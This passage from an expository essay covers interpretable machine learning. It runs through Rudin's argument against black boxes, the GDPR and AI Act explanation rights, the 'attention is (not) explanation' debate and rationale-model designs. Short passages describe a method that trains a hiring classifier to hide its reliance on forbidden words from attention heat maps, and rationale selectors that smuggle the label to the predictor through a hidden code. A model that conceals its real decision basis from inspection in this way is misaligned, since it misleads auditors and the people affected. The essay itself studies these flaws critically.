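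Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also responds to Rudin by arguing that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. But she doesn't approve of every distortion, and she asks how to tell a useful idealization from a deceptive explanation.

Fleisher himself sets a stricter standard for explanations given to people affected by a decision. He argues that if a bank tells an applicant it refused her loan because her income was too low, her low income must be what drove the decision. Otherwise, the bank has failed to respect her right to an explanation. A useful falsehood that gives a developer a rough idea of a network is therefore not enough for an applicant, so Rudin's argument still largely holds for the decisions she is most concerned with.

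### Explanations as a way to find faults

Post-hoc explanations are easier to defend when they are used for debugging. Fleisher and "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, both cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Rudin concedes that explaining a black box would have been enough to reveal the problem with the word "portable".

Explanations don't need to be as reliable for debugging, because a developer only needs an idea of what to check. If LIME gives a high weight to "Posting" in a classifier of newsgroup posts, she can delete the word and run the classifier again, and look for the word in the training data. If LIME was wrong, she has lost an hour. A defendant usually can't run such tests on the model used to rate him.

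Rudin also uses debugging as an argument for interpretable models. She took part in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s and free-text repair tickets. On a fixed dataset, no algorithm did more than 1% better than another. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions about it, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were simple, so interpretability did not reduce accuracy in this project.

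*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* challenges Rudin with numbers. The researchers turned explanations into predictors of their own and compared them with other models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive interpretable model, fitted to the true outcomes | 0.900 |
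| Predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations | 0.895 |

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* concludes that a black box with explanations performs well, because people keep its extra accuracy and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown them.

These figures measure how much the explanations convey about the task, not how well they describe the black box. The black box probably outperforms the additive model at least partly because it uses interactions between features, which a list with one number per feature can't show. If so, its predictions are hardest to explain in the cases where it is right and the additive model is wrong. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy may accept that for a lead of 0.017, but a judge who has to give reasons may not.

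### Two proposed mandates

If interpretable models are as good as Rudin believes, it is puzzling that courts and hospitals pay for black boxes. Her explanation is that nobody can make money from the alternative. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced this model from Florida data:

- Predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
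- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On those data it made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS. But no company could charge for each use of a model that fits on an index card. Rudin adds that companies selling scores don't suffer when a mistake keeps somebody in prison, so they have little reason to be careful.

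Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be safe to publish, because people should have to become more creditworthy to improve their credit score. This argument is persuasive for credit but much less so for some text classifiers. A spammer who knows the weight of every word can replace the words that count most towards a spam label without making the email any less of a nuisance.

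Rudin thinks only policy can overcome the commercial obstacle, and she considers two rules. The first would bar organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box anyway could count as false advertising. Someone could pay developers a lump sum for interpretable models and release the models to the public.

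The weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Everyone could then judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies using a model that is harder to understand.

The first rule would be hard to enforce. Rudin says that no single definition of "interpretable" fits every field, so a regulator would have to choose one for each. It would also have to decide which data and which measure of accuracy to use. Even then, a company could claim that it looked for an interpretable model and found none. Rudin also warns that applying the rule too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning might do some good.

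The reporting rule avoids most of these disputes. But a company could deliberately build a poor interpretable model to make its black box look better. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this. A 2018 contest suggests that requiring companies to try building an interpretable model could lead some to find one that works as well as a black box. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. Rudin helped build an interpretable model instead, which performed no worse than a black box and won a prize.

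Both rules matter most if accurate interpretable models are common. Rudin expects them to be, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She returned to this idea, known as the Rashomon effect, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She still rejects the dilemma, the supposed choice between a simple model and an accurate one. She has also continued to build interpretable models, including a mortality risk score for critical care patients.

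### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, including "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2018 Rudin objected that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025, case C-203/22) gives part of an answer. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the Court's press release. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by not giving her meaningful information, and the court that had to enforce this decision asked what the firm must do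 in practice.

According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the firm has to explain the procedure and principles behind the decision, but it doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. Closed proceedings can be used to protect trade secrets. An explanation that named factors the firm hadn't used would not describe its procedure, so the ruling seems to require some faithfulness. It is much less clear whether a LIME list with a good fidelity score would satisfy a court.

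The ruling can apply to companies that only supply a score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the ruling builds on an earlier judgment about the credit agency SCHUFA, under which a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The seller of a resume classifier probably can't avoid the GDPR by pointing out that the employer makes the final decision.

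The EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement. It would normally apply to a resume classifier but probably not to a comment filter.

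| Rule | What the organisation has to do | May it use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's first mandate | Use the interpretable model | No |
| Rudin's second mandate | Report how accurate interpretable models are | Yes |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | Explain the procedure and principles behind the decision | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role and the decision's main elements | Yes |

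Both European rights apply after a decision about an individual. Rudin's two mandates aim to make people look for an interpretable model beforehand, which neither right requires. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

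It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to matter. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86. But in July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that these include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until that date.

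Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a private employer keeps using the same resume classifier without significant changes, rejected applicants may never be able to use Article 86 and would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

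## Do ordinary attention weights explain a classifier's decision?

Most modern text classifiers have an attention mechanism that gives every token a weight, and software can display these weights as a heat map over the text, which looks like an explanation. Because the weights are part of the computation, a company might hope that its transformer is already the kind of self-explaining model that Rudin asks for.

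### Attention in four steps

A classifier such as BERT puts a special classification token in front of the text and bases its decision on the numbers it has computed for that token. Attention collects those numbers from the words:

1. The network multiplies each token's embedding by three tables of learned numbers. This gives the token three new lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the classification token's query q by each word's key k, number by number, and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by √d, where d is the number of entries in each list.
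3. A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1: αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σ exp(q·kᵤ / √d).
4. The network multiplies each word's value v by its weight and adds up the results: output = Σ αₜvₜ.

BERT does this in 12 layers, each with 12 sets of tables, called heads. The invented classifier below has one layer and one head, and every query, key and value is a single number. The classification token has a query of 1 and an attention weight of 0 on itself. The output is the logit of "positive".

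| Word | Key (= score) | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| dull | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −3.0 | −0.73 |
| film | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | **−0.61** |

A logit of −0.61 corresponds to a 0.35 probability of the positive label, so the classifier chooses the negative one. A heat map of the attention weights would highlight "a", which adds 0.07 toward the positive label, even though only "dull" makes the score negative.

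Weight times value doesn't show a word's whole effect either. Because the weights must add up to 1, deleting "a" raises the weight of "dull" to 0.73 and lowers the score to −2.03. So "a" affects the score substantially here, but only by reducing the weight of "dull".

### Small values and mixed words

In a real network each value is a vector, or list of numbers, and a vector with a larger magnitude adds more to the sum at the same weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of magnitude 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of magnitude 1.

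Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these vector lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT often gives large weights to the separator token, which marks where a passage ends. But separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so most of that attention adds very little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so a heat map is less misleading about them. Even so, BERT reduces the influence of common words by giving them short vectors, and its weights hardly reflect how common a word is.

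In deeper layers, it is also unclear which word a weight refers to. After the first layer, the embedding at the position of "dull" contains information from "a" and "film", and the next layer attends to that mixture. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each embedding in BERT still came from the word at its own position. The median was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. After the last layer, the original word was still the largest single contributor for about 70% of tokens, so the heat map's labels aren't arbitrary, but they leave out most of what the network is attending to.

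### "Attention is not explanation"

The best-known dispute about attention weights began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mostly studied simpler networks, LSTMs that read a text in both directions and have a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

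On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, it was around 0.1. Measuring each word's importance by deleting it gave similar results. Gradients and deletion usually agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace also tried a network that processes each word separately before attention combines them. Its attention weights had a correlation of at least 0.65 with gradients on every classification dataset, which suggests that the LSTM's mixing of words largely caused the low correlations.

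To test the second condition, they kept the rest of the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a high weight. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the network's output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The main exception was a classifier that detected diabetes in hospital notes. When it had found the disease, changing the weights did change the output, probably because the output depended on a few words in the note.

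"A dull film" has such alternatives too. Weights of 0 for "a", 0.337 for "dull" and 0.663 for "film" also give −0.61, but the heat map now highlights "film". Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens in transformers generally when a text has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions. Infinitely many sets of weights then normally give exactly the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so this applies to any text of 66 tokens or more.

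The alternative weights can still have some things in common. Any weights that produce −0.61 in the small example must give "dull" a weight between 0.23 and 0.34, because no other word has a negative value. Brunner and colleagues use the same idea to separate the part of the weights that affects a head's output from the part that doesn't. They found that the large weights on the separator token in BERT's middle layers belong mostly to the part that doesn't affect the output.

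### "Attention is not not explanation"

Jain and Wallace had conceded that a network might never produce the weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made this their main objection. The network computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, while Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so we should expect many combinations of weights to give the same result, and the existence of one explanation doesn't make another false.

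Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by retraining them with the same weight on every word. The table shows their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, next to Jain and Wallace's correlations. Where the table gives a range, it spans the averages for the two classes.

| Task | Correlation of attention with gradients | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights |
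|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.938 | 0.899 |

Attention looked worst on the baseball and hockey posts, where it also made almost no difference to the classifier's performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from their later tests, arguing that nobody should expect an explanation from an unnecessary part of the model. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't help a user who sees a heat map from such a classifier.

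They then trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights separately for each text, but it worked. On film reviews, one such network had very different attention weights and an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original's.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the original weights were at least better at finding informative words. They passed the weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. So ordinary training had led the network to put weight on useful words.

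However, the original network did not need to focus its attention on useful words to classify reviews well. The imitator did just as well with its attention on less useful words, presumably because an LSTM carries information from one position to the next. A user who sees only the heat map can't tell which of the two networks produced it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention, and defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations.

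### Why not measure the words directly?

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that neither side had asked what people want to learn from attention weights. Most people who display them want to know which input words mattered to the prediction, and other methods already measure that. Gradients and tests that remove a word account for the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe only one step in it. Researchers even judged attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could have used the gradients directly.

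Convenience is a weak reason to use attention weights as explanations, since computing a gradient takes one extra line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also describe a method by other researchers that trains a network to put little attention weight on forbidden words while still relying on them. A company could use this method to hide a hiring classifier's reliance on such words from anyone checking its attention heat map.

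They don't claim that the alternatives are good explanations in every sense. A list of word scores shows little about how a deep network combined the words, and removing words creates unfamiliar texts. They also warn against generalising from text classification, because a text classifier does almost as well with random attention weights, while a translation system does much worse if every word gets the same weight.

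### Three explanations of one small transformer

These arguments rested mostly on experiments. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* instead derives formulas for the attention, gradient and LIME explanations of a transformer with a single layer. For one head, and with w for the weights of the final layer, the scores for the word at position t are:

- Attention: αₜ
- Gradient: αₜ Wᵥᵀw + (αₜ / √d) · (w·vₜ − Σ αₛ w·vₛ) · Wₖᵀq
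- LIME, for long texts and up to a constant factor: approximately αₜ w·vₜ − αₕ w·vₕ

Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce the values and keys. h is the "unknown" token that replaces a word when LIME removes it. The gradient is a list of numbers that the user still has to combine into one score.

All three contain αₜ, so they can resemble one another. But only the gradient and LIME contain the value and the final layer. If the final layer cancels a word's value, w·vₜ is zero and the word adds nothing to the output, however large its attention weight is. The value also supplies the sign, while attention weights can't be negative. The second half of the gradient covers how a word can change the output by drawing weight away from words with different values, as "a" did in the small example.

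In LIME's formula, a word's score depends on the token that replaces it, and is near zero if that token would have contributed about as much as the word.

In one review, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against the film. Attention gave its highest score to "popular".

The paper concludes that the post-hoc methods capture more than attention weights do. In a network this small, though, it is easy to add most of the missing information by multiplying each weight by w·vₜ before displaying it. The formulas are therefore an argument against showing the weights alone. They don't cover the mixing in deeper layers, where this multiplication would not be enough.

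### Newer comparisons

*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, July 2026) compared SHAP with attention on four transformers, including BERT and DeBERTa. Firmawan and Darnoto removed the tokens that each method scored highest from film reviews and from tweets that people had labelled as hate speech or not. SHAP scored higher than attention for every model on both datasets.

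SHAP has an advantage in this test because it also scores words by removing them. The best hate speech classifier was right 91.3% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 94.2% of the time, because only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech. An explanation can be faithful to a poor classifier, but the film reviews, where accuracy reached 95.6%, are better evidence.

Attention sometimes does better than gradients. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models by keeping only the top fifth of the tokens and comparing the result with random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance level. On short sentences from film reviews, attention beat gradients in all seven models when the researchers deleted the other words. But its win rates were only between 45% and 68%, so both explanations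 were often weak. On full-length reviews, attention's win rate reached 95% for one model.

The win rate also depended heavily on how the researchers removed words. For one Llama model that judged pairs of sentences, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when they deleted the remaining words and 42.6% when they replaced them with text from other examples. Agreement with the words people had highlighted had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value).

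*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) suggests that attention weights contain useful information but that people combine them badly. For each token, Mihaila takes 24 weights from BERT's last layer. These are the weights from the classification token to that token, and back, in each of 12 heads. A small network with 16 hidden units converts them into an importance score for the token, while BERT stays unchanged.

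The small network learns from examples in which people, or for two of the three tasks a language model, marked the words that justify the label. Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third, against words that people had marked:

| Method | Film-review sentences | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mapping | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Average attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
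| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

The learned mapping has the best F1 on all three tasks. On grammatical errors, random marking beat all twelve established methods, so the scores on that task are a poor basis for ranking them. Another of the twelve, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights through all the layers to trace how the model mixes information from different words. Sarpong and Commey call it one of two standard methods for transformers, but it scored only 0.133 on the film-review sentences.

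All these scores measure plausibility, or how well an explanation agrees with human judgments. Suppose BERT labels a post hateful because it mentions a religion, while people mark the insult beside it. The learned mapping would score better by highlighting the insult, but this would hide the fault that a moderator most needs to see. Mihaila rightly considers tests that remove words unreliable and therefore prefers human judgments, but agreement with people still isn't evidence of how BERT made its decision.

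### What attention would need

A heat map over words can explain a decision only if each attention weight applies to the word it is shown on. The network must therefore not mix information between words before the attention layer shown in the map, or must mix so little that this still holds. Jain and Wallace's word-by-word network meets this condition, but BERT doesn't.

The display would also have to show what each weight multiplies and whether the product counts for or against the label. All information about the text would have to pass through the weighted sum, or the network could rely on a word with no visible weight. Even then, the products would explain only the sum. To explain why "dull" got a weight of 0.24 and not 0.73, the model would also have to show the scores of all the words, which together determine each weight.

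Ordinary training is unlikely to produce any of this, because it rewards correct labels, and the imitator produced correct labels with misleading attention weights. A designer has to build the restrictions into the model, as in some self-explaining classifiers, and then change the weights and the words to check that the decision changes accordingly.

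## How can a text classifier be built so that its attention explains the decision?

A designer who wants attention to explain a classifier's decision has four options. The first is to make attention all-or-nothing, so that the part of the model that decides never receives most of the words. The second is to keep ordinary attention but stop information from different words mixing before the weights are applied. The third is to apply the weights to fixed word scores, and the fourth is to rebuild the network so that every step, including attention, multiplies its input by something. Each option guarantees something that BERT's attention doesn't, but leaves part of the model as hard to follow as before.

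### Deciding from a few words

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits the model into two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole text and keeps or drops each word, in effect giving it an attention weight of 1 or 0. The predictor receives only the kept words, which form the rationale.

Nobody tells the selector which words to keep. Training looks for the two networks that together minimise

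cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ · (words kept) + λ₂ · (switches between kept and dropped)

The λ₁ term makes rationales short, and the λ₂ term groups the selected words into phrases. Keeping two neighbouring words in the middle of a review adds 2λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the loss, while keeping two separate words there adds 2λ₁ + 4λ₂. Networks normally learn through small adjustments, but a word is either kept or dropped. Lei and colleagues therefore drew random selections and adjusted the selector to make those with a lower loss more likely.

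The rationale model was tested on beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and palate. For one five-star look rating, it selected the words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the rationale. In 994 reviews, people had marked which sentences discussed which aspect, and 96.3% of the words the model selected for look came from the right sentences, compared with 80.6% for an attention model and 38.3% for a linear model. For palate, the rationale model scored 80.2%. These percentages show that the selector finds the relevant sentences, but not how the predictor uses the selected words.

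Training by random selection is unreliable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained one version of the model on film-review sentences with five different random seeds, and its F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. It also tended to keep either the whole text or nothing. Their own method, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary BERT classifier and score each word's importance to it by any method, such as attention weights or gradients.
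2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring phrase, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the kept words.

The scores in the first step don't have to be faithful, because the first classifier doesn't make the final decision. The table shows F1 for the best version of each method:

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
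|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH loses little performance on long texts and the most on single sentences, where 20% of the text is only three or four words. A designer can also cap how many words a jointly trained model keeps. SPECTRA, a method described in *CREST* (2023), never keeps more than a chosen share of the words and is easier to train than random selection.

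A dropped word can't reach the predictor. In FRESH, the new classifier receives the kept words themselves rather than embeddings that already mix in information from the rest of the text. Such mixing makes BERT's heat maps ambiguous. With this separation, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a user can object either that the model ignored an important word or that the selected words don't support the label. A developer can likewise tell whether the model chose the wrong words or misjudged the right ones.

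Jain and colleagues admit that FRESH doesn't explain why it selected a rationale or how the predictor uses it. For example, if the rationale is the phrase "not good", the user doesn't know what each word contributed.

### Can the selector give away the answer?

The selector reads the whole text and is usually a neural network, so it could work out the label itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that keeps the first word of a positive review and the first two words of a negative one. "A great film" becomes "a" and "a dull film" becomes "a dull", so the predictor can tell the label by counting the words. Such a model could be as accurate as any black box and its rationales would satisfy the guarantee, but they would not explain how it chose the label.

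Readers would see that "a" is not a reason for praise. But Zheng and colleagues also imagine a selector that first decides on a label and then keeps the three words that best fit it. Those rationales would look sensible but wouldn't show why the selector chose the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It classifies the review as negative because of that word but sends "disappointed" to the predictor, perhaps because it was trained to select the words that people mark. From "disappointed", the predictor also outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the label, yet "Iran" is not in the explanation.

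There is some evidence that real selections carry hidden information. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a rationale model's decision from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without seeing any words. On film reviews, the network was right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2% for FRESH, compared with 50% for random guessing. The pattern might be informative for a harmless reason, such as unhappy reviewers tending to put their verdict in a different place. And 69% is too low for the positions alone to account for the predictor's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg say the result shows only that nothing prevents the predictor from using the pattern, not that it does.

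In an example from a trained model in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), a review calls a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross", "like swamp water", but the original method selects "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no" as the rationale. A version in which the selector predicts the label before choosing words does worse, selecting ". looks", "no" and "no".

To fix this, the paper adds a third network, trained to predict the label from the dropped words. Training rewards the selector when this network predicts badly, which discourages dropping good evidence. With all three networks, the rationale becomes "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The third network should also help with the "Iran" review, because if "Iran" predicts the label, training penalizes the selector for dropping it.

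Zheng and colleagues reply that the selector could keep all the good evidence and still include its code of one or two opening words, and the predictor could then ignore everything except the code. The third network can't rule this out, but the rationale would at least show the user "Iran", which is an improvement on one that omits it.

FRESH is another partial defence. Its selector and predictor are trained separately, so they can't develop a code jointly, and the selections have a fixed length, which rules out codes based on the number of words. However, the predictor learns from any regularities in the selections, including accidental ones. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test on film reviews, the pattern of selected positions predicted FRESH's decisions less accurately than it predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' method, but on medical trials it predicted FRESH's more accurately (38.9%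 against 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%).

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, in a procedure they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first labels the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same label, and the program checks that they do. The selector can't influence a decision already made, and the classifier loses no accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg also train the predictor on partly masked texts so that it can classify fragments.

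This prevents the selector from passing on a code, but words outside the rationale can now influence the decision directly, and rationale models were attractive because they ruled that out. By the test that Gao and colleagues propose, the explanation is also no longer built in, because changing the selection doesn't change the label. It is now a post-hoc explanation with a check for sufficiency. In the "Iran" example, "disappointed" would pass the check if that word alone also got a negative label, and the real reason would stay hidden.

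Zheng and colleagues conclude that people need to understand the selector itself. They tested how predictable two trained selectors were by replacing single words in film-review sentences with close synonyms, such as "author" for "writer". When the label stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 34% of cases for one selector and 23% for the other. For the first, which was also more accurate, most of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten of the model's decisions and had to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, about what guessing would give.

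A changing rationale doesn't prove that the selector is using a hidden code. If three words in a review would each justify the label, the selector could switch between them harmlessly. But someone who disputes a decision wants to know why the selector left out a word, and these results suggest that even experts couldn't explain that.

### Stopping the words from blending together

A less drastic approach is to keep every word and make ordinary attention weights more meaningful. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, start from the observation that attention weights hardly matter if the values they weight are nearly the same. Suppose an LSTM turns two words into the numbers 1.0 and 1.1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.01, and swapping them gives 1.09, so the output barely changes. If the numbers were 1.0 and −1.0, swapping the weights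 would change the output from 0.8 to −0.8.

An LSTM produces a vector for each position, and Mohankumar and colleagues measure how similar these vectors are by their conicity, which is the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of all the vectors. A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. Ordinary LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77, while vectors with random directions would have scored at most 0.30. This similarity helps explain why Jain and Wallace could shuffle the attention weights with so little effect.

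Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to lower conicity. The Diversity LSTM adds conicity to the training loss to penalise similar vectors. The Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new vector the part that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier ones.

On film reviews, the Diversity LSTM had a conicity of 0.08, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary LSTM, and its accuracy was one percentage point lower, at 88.5%. The Orthogonal LSTM lost more accuracy on some tasks. When classifying hospital notes for diabetes, it was 87.1% accurate, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary LSTM and 92.0% for the Diversity LSTM.

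The Diversity LSTM's attention weights also reflected its decisions more closely than the ordinary LSTM's did. Shuffling them changed the output considerably, and removing the most heavily weighted vectors reversed decisions sooner. Punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp reviews. It received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention but 3.1% of the Diversity LSTM's. The correlation between attention and gradients on these reviews rose from 0.55 to 0.79.

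But neither method ensures that a vector represents its own word. A constraint on similarity only makes the vectors at "film" and "dull" differ, so the network could satisfy it while storing information about "dull" at "film" and vice versa. The heat map would then highlight "film" when "dull" was responsible for the decision. The higher correlation with gradients suggests that this doesn't usually happen, since gradients trace the computation back to the input words. The design doesn't prevent it, though, so a user has to check each classifier.

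Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, bring the word itself back in. Their method, called task-scaling or TaSc, gives each word in the vocabulary a score that is the same wherever the word occurs. The network multiplies this score by the attention weight and the usual context-dependent vector:

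output = Σ αₜ · sₜ · hₜ

Here αₜ is the attention weight, sₜ is the fixed score of the word at position t, and hₜ is the vector from the underlying network, such as an LSTM or BERT. In the simplest version, the model learns one number per word and multiplies it by the sum of the word's embedding entries to get the score.

The classifiers' F1 scores stayed about the same, but the effect on the explanations depends on how people read them. Chrysostomou and Aletras removed words in order of importance until the predicted label changed. When they ranked words by attention weight times its gradient, the simplest version of TaSc roughly halved the share of words they had to remove, from 32% to 17% with one attention mechanism and from 41% to 21% with another. On hospital notes averaging 2,180 words, the number of words removed fell from 220 to 44.

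With the raw attention weights, which heat maps normally show, the share only fell from 44% to 39% and from 60% to 52%. Removing the word with the highest weight even reversed fewer decisions than before, 7.3% instead of 8.4% with the first mechanism. This is probably because a word's influence now also depends on its fixed score, which the raw weight leaves out. TaSc therefore works best with a gradient calculation, which is a post-hoc method. The product also still includes the context-dependent vector, so TaSc can't guarantee that a weight refers to only one word.

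### Fixed word scores with changeable weights

The remaining source of confusion is that context-dependent vector, and a designer can remove it altogether. Suppose each word has one fixed score and a network decides only how much weight each score gets. For a text containing "dull" and "charming", the calculation might be:

| Word | Fixed score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −2.0 | 0.7 | −1.40 |
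| charming | +1.5 | 0.3 | +0.45 |
| **Logit of "positive"** | | | **−0.95** |

The probability of "positive" is 0.28. The sum is exact, and both scores mean the same in every text. But the table doesn't explain why "dull" gets a weight of 0.7. If the network had swapped the two weights, the same words and scores would give a logit of +0.45 and a positive label. The decision in this example therefore depends on weights from a network that nobody can interpret.

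One score per word is also too restrictive. The toy classifier from earlier gives "good" a logit of 2.20, "not" −0.41 and "not good" −2.20. If weights must be positive and add up to 1, the logit of "not good" has to lie between −0.41 and 2.20, so it can't be as low as −2.20.

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, get around this by giving each word several fixed vectors, which they call sense vectors. For each sense number, a network distributes weights over the words of the text. The model multiplies every sense vector by its weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into scores for the possible outputs:

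output = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗⱼ · C(wordⱼ)ₗ

Here C(wordⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the word at position j, and αₗⱼ is its weight. With two senses per word, and a single number in place of each vector, this is enough to reproduce "not good":

| Word | Sense 1 | Sense 2 | Logit when the word is alone |
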